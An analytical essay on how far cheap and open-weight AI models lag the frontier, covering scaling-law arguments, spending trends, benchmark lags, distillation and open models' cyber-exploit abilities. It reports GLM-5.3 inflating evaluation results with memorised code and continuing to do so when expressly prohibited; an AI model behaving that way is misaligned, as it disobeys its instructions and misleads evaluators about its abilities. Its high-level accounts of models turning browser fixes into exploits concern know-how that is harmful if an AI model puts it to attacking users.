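Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the spread of a given ability to smaller budgets, and "performance effect" for the rise in what any one budget can buy. In their example, a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual each keep their own spending constant over time. A model gains some ability X once its performance passes a threshold.

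1. At the start, nobody can afford a model with X.
2. After one round of efficiency gains, the big spender has X. The other two have better models than before, but still without X.
3. After another round, the moderate firm has X.
4. After a third, the individual has X. By now the firm and the big spender have models well beyond it.

So the news that anyone can now train a model with X is compatible with the leader being as far ahead as ever.

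The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leading developers raise their budgets and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. But developers also sell access to their models or publish the weights, which lets people use models they could not have trained themselves.

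The leader's advantage also depends on having room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add almost nothing. When a leader has almost no room left to improve, the access effect still lets everyone else catch up.

### When a fixed budget starts to catch up

Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT researchers who forecast wide diffusion, turn this into an equation. They judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of human text. For a model trained as efficiently as possible with *C* operations, they use

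*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, because no model could predict human text perfectly. More computing shrinks the part above the floor, but slowly. Halving that part takes almost 90 times as many operations.

Three yearly growth factors drive the rest of the argument:

- *h* = 1.4 for hardware, the growth in operations per dollar.
- *a* = 2.8 for algorithms, the growth in what each operation achieves.
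- *i* = 3.57 for investment, the growth in the leader's spending. The computing used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022, and dividing by 1.4 leaves the part due to money.

Since only the leader's spending grows, effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and algorithms, grows 3.9-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. If both start with *C*₀ operations, the difference in loss after *t* years is

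*A* × [(*ha*)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α) − *A* × [(*hai*)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α)

where *A* is 1070 and α is 0.155. The difference is zero at the start, and both terms eventually shrink to nothing, so the gap has to rise and then fall. The table works this out for a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
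|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

Setting the rate of change of the difference to zero gives the date of the peak:

*t* = ln[ln(*hai*) / ln(*ha*)] / (α × ln *i*)

With these numbers, the leader's advantage peaks 3.3 years after the fixed budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. For a budget of $1,000, the 3.3 years start in 2017. The length of this period doesn't depend on the starting budget, so it is the same for a richer developer whose budget stops growing, but it starts later.

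However, the timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, this formula puts the peak at about nine years, which the paper rounds to "about 10 years".

The gap also takes much longer to close than to open. With the main exponent, it falls to half its peak after about nine years and to a tenth after 17 or 18. By year ten the leader is so near the floor that most of the gap is the cheap model's own distance from it. From then on, how quickly the gap closes depends almost entirely on how fast cheap training improves.

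Gundlach and colleagues use a separate calculation to forecast a faster catch-up for people who only run models. They consider a user who pays one cent per million tokens, and assume that the size of model this buys grows ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they found. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so the user's effective compute grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, against the leader's 14-fold. They acknowledge that this counts some algorithmic progress twice, but the user would still catch up quickly without the factor of 2.8. The calculation depends on somebody offering the best model at roughly what it costs to run.

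Their check against real models gave mixed results. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which fits the inference version. For training, they had to use a model's size as a stand-in for its training budget, and only open-weight developers publish sizes. This rough evidence suggested that the gap was constant or growing. The gap between low-priced models and the best ones was largest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training equation predicts.

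### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

In the table, the difference in loss shrinks after year three while the ratio keeps growing. Both columns compare the same two models, so whether the gap closes depends on which measure matters to the user.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when the gap closes, and it considerably limits the conclusion of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Its five authors include all three who wrote the earlier paper. Like that paper, it compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers goes to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. On a mighty measure, the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

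They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more computing never lowers the score. Both developers approach the same limit, and the leader can't go past it. Scores from 0 to 100% are therefore meek, however different the models are.

A measure with no upper limit can also be meek, but only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. (The proof also assumes that the measure grows fairly regularly.) The double logarithm matters because, in the long run, the leader's compute has roughly twice as many digits as the follower's. Taking one logarithm turns this into a ratio of about two, and taking another turns the ratio into a constant difference. If a measure grows more slowly than the double logarithm, the difference shrinks toward zero. The double logarithm rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^25 to 10^50 operations, so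 in practice a measure that keeps rising noticeably with compute is mighty.

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The longest task with an even chance of success has ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and about 693 at 0.1%. The model can therefore do tasks ten times as long when its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, even though so small a gain makes it look near its ceiling.

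Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would value this improvement differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job. If the AI takes ten steps between the first engineer's checks, the better model succeeds 99% of the time instead of 90%, which leaves almost nothing to gain. For the second engineer, the next tenfold reduction in errors will be worth as much as the last.

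Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the same point over time with METR's time horizons. In their calculation, both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. By March 2033, the leader has a 99.9% success rate on four-hour tasks and the fixed-budget developer has 92%. But the leader's 50% horizon is then about 14,000 hours, roughly seven years of full-time work, while the fixed-budget developer's is 67 hours. They call these estimates stylised, and using METR's more recent doubling times would widen the difference in horizons.

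The formula for *n* steps comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to go wrong and that models never correct themselves. The paper tested these assumptions by having models do a trivial task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, even when the models were larger. Models that reason before answering avoided this problem, and the best of them in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The formula therefore overestimates how well some models do on long tasks, but it underestimates others because real agents can notice and fix mistakes.

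There is some direct evidence that time horizon rises with training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, and the same exponent fitted both families well. The paper estimates many of the horizons from other benchmarks, though, and growth levelled off a little among the largest models. The levelling off may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data.

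Loss predicts task horizon less closely than the formula suggests. If the leader's errors per step fell only as fast as its loss above the floor, the length of task it could do would double every 20 months. METR measured doubling times of about a third of that or less. Most of the growth in horizons must therefore come from something other than better text prediction, probably including training by trial and error and longer reasoning, neither of which the meek-models equation covers.

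### Do better methods reach everyone?

The equation assumes that a developer with a fixed budget gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which tested whether new methods help large training runs more than small ones and concluded that the difference was negligible.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute this. They trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much computing each method saved. Most innovations saved less than half, and the ones they tested together reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a better one.

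The estimated total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets typical of notable models in 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold over a decade, less than the gain from hardware. These are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the experiments leave out better data and everything after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also allows that the same innovation may improve a large training run more than a small one.

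In a pessimistic case, the leader still gains 2.8-fold a year from algorithms, but the fixed-budget developer gains only 1.35-fold, or 20-fold over ten years. The gap then peaks after 4.6 years instead of 3.3 and is twice as large at its peak. After ten years the difference in loss is 0.30 instead of 0.09. The gap still closes eventually, but not by much within the decade. A budget of $1,000 buys far more than 10^16 operations, so the result for a developer with that budget probably lies between the two cases.

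Secrecy could have a similar effect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They estimated separate effects for training compute, progress shared across the industry, and each developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 over the period, while the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

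Developers' own methods mattered more for small models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues credit shared and private methods about equally for the drop. This counts against the meek-models argument, because about half of the progress that makes cheap models good comes from methods that particular companies keep private. The analysis may understate how much secret methods matter at today's frontier, because it excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of compute for the largest closed models.

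Neither finding overturns the theorem. Fogelson and colleagues point out that on a measure with a ceiling, the follower will close the gap as long as some shared progress never stops, though it takes longer if that progress is slower.

### Can the leader keep raising its budget?

The leader's budget cannot grow 3.57-fold a year for long. At that rate, a developer that spent $1,000 on training in 2017 would spend over $100 trillion in 2037, about a year's output of the world economy.

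Spending is still growing quickly, but at lower rates. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies was growing 70% a year. Growth has since sped up. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the same five spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027.

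These totals cover spending on data centres of every kind, and one developer's training budget can grow faster than the total if it takes a larger share. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their shares, and that this must end once they use most of the world's AI computing. After that, their growth depends on how fast the industry can add computing capacity.

Money may run short first. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, the rating agency Moody's expects spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027 but warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow it.

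Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if training budgets stop growing after five years, and found little change in the difference in loss. In the $1,000 example, the difference at year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. But the ratio would be 2.7 instead of 7.2, because it stops growing when the leader's extra spending stops growing. A spending freeze would therefore affect comparisons of task length far more than comparisons of average accuracy.

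Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar result by modeling slower growth in computing. In their model, time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing for research and training, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of time horizon. When they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. They started from the seven-month doubling time, which already looks too slow, so the delays are a better guide than the dates. A slowdown would help followers catch up partly because the frontier would advance more slowly.

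### When only rank counts

If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it whether it is ahead by 20 points or a hundredth of a point. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures positional and concede that their framework can't describe them, because the reward depends on several developers' abilities at once. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading, lawsuits and the competition for audiences as examples.

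Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so by the fixed standard of human play, engines with little computing power have caught up completely. They may not catch up with stronger engines. A common way to rate players gives each one a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. In several board games, researchers have found that strength rises as a power of training compute. If that continued, a leader whose compute grew faster than a follower's would eventually win almost every game. The leader's advantage would stop growing only where players approach perfect play or most games end in a draw.

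Dangerous abilities can belong to either type. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon mostly requires a model to pass a threshold of ability, and once cheap models pass it, the leader's extra ability doesn't undo the harm. Breaking into a defended network depends more on relative ability, as chess does, because the defender can use AI too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their head start to build defences, and that even if performance reached a ceiling, they could run more copies of their models than an attacker could. They are less hopeful about biology, where a somewhat weaker model might design a toxin that the best model can't counter.

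### When AI improves its developer's methods

The most serious objection to the meek-models argument is that the leader's model may help build the next one, as in *AI 2027*. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023. METR estimates that progress inside Anthropic has accelerated, mostly because AI helps with research, which suggests that this is already happening. The leader's algorithmic factor in the equation would then rise above 2.8, while everyone else's would stay the same or, if the leader shares less, fall.

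How much automated research can speed up AI progress depends on whether the work is limited by researchers or by computing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is limited by computing for experiments, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another possible limit. If the best new algorithms help only in very large training runs, automated researchers can discover them faster than a company can acquire the chips to use them.

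That limit would slow the leader without helping a small developer much. A developer with a fixed budget can't use an algorithm that needs an enormous training run, even if the algorithm leaks. The small developer would still reach the maximum score, at its own pace, on measures that have one. On open-ended measures, self-improvement would make the leader's advantage grow faster for as long as the self-improvement lasted.

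### What the theory implies for 2036

The equation can give a rough ten-year forecast for a budget that was enough for a state-of-the-art model in 2023, the starting date that Gundlach and colleagues use for models with seven billion parameters. The table shows how the forecast changes when only the scaling exponent varies and their growth factors stay the same.

| Exponent | Leader's advantage in loss peaks | Share of the peak advantage left in 2036 |
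|---|---|---|
| 0.155, the main estimate | 2026 | 25% |
| 0.093, measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2028 | 63% |
| 0.057, the older estimate | 2032 | 93% |

All three exponents come from published experiments, which used different data and training practices. The theory is therefore compatible with the gap having mostly closed by 2036 or having barely begun to close. Slower growth in the leader's spending would make the gap smaller in every row, while secret or scale-dependent methods would make it larger.

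We can be more confident that the answer depends on how AI is used. For work that only has to meet a fixed standard, such as accurate translation or competent tutoring, cheap models should get close to the best ones, and many may do so well before 2036. When the value comes from completing ever longer projects or beating a rival, falling costs are no reason to expect the leader's advantage to disappear. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival country's computing power only delays it in abilities with a ceiling but can keep it behind in abilities without one.

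The theory can't show which kind most of the economy will be. It also can't predict whether a company will release its best model, because it describes only what developers could build.

It also doesn't describe the developers who currently supply most people with open-weight models. A developer that had held its budget at GPT-4's level since March 2023, and so moved at 55% of the frontier's pace, would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. The best open-weight models were about four months behind. Cheaper computing alone can't explain a lag that short, so their developers must also have been raising their budgets, learning from the leaders' methods or copying the leaders' models.

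## How far behind the frontier is the AI that anyone can download?

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag between downloadable models and the frontier stayed at roughly zero for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Since then, estimates of the lag have ranged from about one month to ten, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model.

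Chinese developers have set most of the open-weight records since Llama 3.1, so the lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are now nearly the same. Before Llama 3.1, Chinese open-weight models were much further behind than Western ones. This probably helps explain why Epoch's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, while its averages for open-weight models are three and four months.

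### The measurements

Epoch's three-month figure covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch averaged the lags at every score on the ECI and got 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The individual lags varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2, for example, matched GPT-4 after about 14 months.

The four-month figure for January to May 2026 is averaged over days rather than scores, and it lies well inside the older interval, so the two numbers are weak evidence that the gap has grown. The evidence that a gap existed in 2026 is clearer. Epoch AI puts the difference for that period at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, compared with an interval of 0 to 14 for the earlier period.

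The shortest lags come from the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb (2026), calculates the lag for the 23 of 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier one. On 17 June 2026 the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

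The US government tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which finds much longer lags. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out one day before V4 Pro, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

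Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap only in cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on several simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

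The broadest comparison is the analysis that put DeepSeek's R1 model 4.3 months behind o1-preview. It covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open-weight model matched a closed model's earlier score. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

Three open-weight models that led in the spring and summer of 2026, all from Chinese developers, illustrate the disagreement. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The results for GLM-5.2 include those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

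| Lag in months, by test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | 2 | under 2 | – |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, preliminary | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 | – |
| AISI, simulated networks | over 7 | just under 7 | – |
| CAISI, cyber | – | 4 | – |
| CAISI, all fields | 8 | 6 | – |

The newest figures date from the autumn of 2026 and each cover a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On 16 October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

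### Why one model can be two months behind and eight months behind

DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of scores can be correct, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a test of rewriting working programs in another programming language that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

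GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test of software engineering but scored 42% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The obvious explanation is that developers train their models on problems similar to those in public tests, or fail to filter the test questions out of their training data.

Some of the contrast, though, arises simply because a test can't show which model is ahead when every recent model scores near the maximum. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, also scored at least 90%.

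Memorised training data can also raise scores without deliberate tuning. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code even when this was expressly prohibited. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation can inflate the scores of both kinds of model. It shortens the measured lag only if it inflates the scores of open-weight models more.

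Private tests can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and these companies may run a model slightly less well than its developer does. This doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

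The measured gap depends on which skill is tested about as much as on whether the questions are secret. Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for web design, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, and was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips. But it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. scaling01 points out that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, so the index is a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no cyber tests or serious mathematics. Open-weight models also do worse on tasks with many dependent steps, which is why they lag further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks.

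Each lag also applies only to a particular score. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in reaching 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Fable 5 had already scored 60, which no open-weight model had yet matched. scaling01 extrapolated the trend in Chinese models and estimated an 11-month wait for one to match Claude Mythos Preview, about twice Kimi K3's lag on the same index. Comparisons of this kind also exclude models that developers haven't released.

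### Is the lag shrinking?

According to yaroslavvb, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found instead that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two models came out less than a month apart, yet a trend is likely to fall if it starts with V3 and rise if it starts with R1. Neither trend is therefore much help in forecasting the next two years.

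In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

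Their result for GLM-5.2 is credible because CAISI independently placed the model level with GPT-5.2. The halving is less certain because it rests on only three eras, and the result for each depends on which model counts as the first and which benchmarks define the era. For cyber skills, AISI found that the lag had narrowed by July 2026, but Epoch's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range. Overall, the evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated within a few months of its average since early 2025, with no clear trend.

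Benchmarks may also understate the gap in real work. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software as well as the limits of benchmarks. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. Both examples are anecdotes, but the second suggests that some skilled users don't mind being a few months behind.

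### Models that fit on a home computer

Most people can't run the leading open-weight models on a computer they own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card has 32. Users will mostly rent the model from a hosting company, which gives them a choice of suppliers but not a private copy.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that fits on a large gaming card when compressed. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's ECI in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and the score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the gap still seems to be about a year.

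The private, uncensorable AI that enthusiasts hope for is some months behind the best open-weight models, which in turn are behind the closed ones. How far behind home users are also depends on graphics-card memory, which model developers don't control.

### Training budgets and borrowed methods

Like cheaper computing, larger budgets probably can't explain such a short lag, judging by Epoch's estimates of training compute. DeepSeek used about three times as much computing for V4 Pro in April 2026 as for V3 in December 2024, which is slower growth than the historical fivefold a year for the largest models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a quarter of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150, although GPT-5 used 11 times as much computing by Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate.

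The companies are also much smaller than their American rivals. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion between May 2025 and August 2026. But Z.ai can now raise far more money than its sales would suggest. It went public in January 2026 valued at $7 billion, was worth about $65 billion by July, and plans a second listing in Shanghai.

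Followers need less computing power because they don't have to find out which ideas work. Cloutier and colleagues think nothing stays secret forever, and they describe a cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough and sells a product based on it, then others work out what it did and reproduce it. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that shared methods account for a good part of the progress in smaller models.

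The lag could grow if the next gains depend on larger models rather than new ideas. Scaling01 reports that several American developers are working on models with around ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, and that Mythos is rumoured to be that large already. Developers behind the frontier may not have the chips to train or serve models of that size.

### How much does distillation matter?

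The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their models better, but if it contributes little, stricter access would mainly inconvenience customers.

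In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

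Some circumstantial evidence supports the American view. Anthropic has several times traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies. The small training budgets are also consistent with this view, since a model that learns from a stronger model's answers can skip much of the trial and error. scaling01 looked for the point when Chinese progress became unnaturally fast, and found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power, data and talent.

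But scaling01 considers this a poor way to estimate when distillation happened, and lists other causes that would produce the same pattern. Catching up is easier than leading because the leader has shown what is possible. The index measures visible skills that developers can train for directly. Studying the two fastest-growing Chinese companies also means selecting the ones whose gambles succeeded. Kimi K3's first place in web design is also hard to explain by copying alone, because a pure imitation of Fable 5 should not beat Fable 5.

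People also use "distillation" to mean different things. In the strict sense, it needs close access to the stronger model. In a looser sense, it includes asking a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers, which takes far less data and is harder for a developer to spot. An official who counts grading and a researcher who doesn't could therefore disagree about how much distillation there is, even if they agree on every fact. Scaling01 concludes that some of the Chinese gains come from distillation and that nobody outside the companies knows how much. That seems right, so forecasts that depend on stopping distillation should have wide error bars.

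A firmer limit is that nobody can distil a model without querying it or at least collecting its outputs. If American developers sell their best models only to vetted customers, those trying to catch up will have to learn from weaker models or steal access.

### Someone has to decide to publish

The lag of open-weight models depends on whether the companies that build strong models publish their weights. Meta did so with Llama, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, while the best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Measured by their central scores, Muse Spark was about two months behind the first closed model to match it, and Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the first to match its own score. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag in April would have been less than half as long,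 without any change in what developers knew how to build.

Other Western developers publish models well below their best. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, and two days later began selling GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total. Near-frontier open weights therefore come mainly from a handful of Chinese companies.

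Those companies have begun to hesitate before releasing weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but at first gave it only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI's and Anthropic's standing requirement that organisations register to use their most capable cyber models. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use.

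Two weeks add little to a lag of several months, but the lag would grow much longer if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba already offers some of its largest Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, only as hosted services, so a Chinese developer can compete at the frontier without publishing its best models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did the same, the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month until someone else published a better model, even if Chinese AI kept pace with American AI.

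### When a threshold matters more than the lag

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. After a closed model gains a dangerous cyber ability, defenders have about four to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards. The lag doesn't indicate which abilities will arrive in that time or how much harm they could do.

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models suddenly gained one such ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*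 (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. The testers used different methods, but a rise from none to 12% within a month would barely change the average lag between open and closed models.

Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use, succeeded in 56 of the 410 attempts. The near-tie between the two models probably overstates how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier, because the strongest closed models did far better in the government tests. Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 simulated multistage attacks, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. But Irregular first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

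An attacker doesn't need a frontier model, or even a reliable one. Kimi K3 took over one of AISI's simulated company networks, which had no active defenders, in one attempt out of ten. A success rate that a developer would consider poor may be good enough for a criminal, since AISI estimates that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46.

Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In Epoch's test of October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have had to open a web page. Mythos Preview had already done something similar for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes in tests by Anthropic. Anthropic could decide who used that model, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from people who have downloaded it.

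The threshold differs between programs. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to get the same result on Chrome and failed, though a better model might succeed, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw behind the attacks in an update on 27 October. Epoch has urged software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. That would protect users however far open-weight models are behind the frontier. A longer lag behind the frontier would not protect them from the model that people have already downloaded.

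## What vetted institutions get that the public does not

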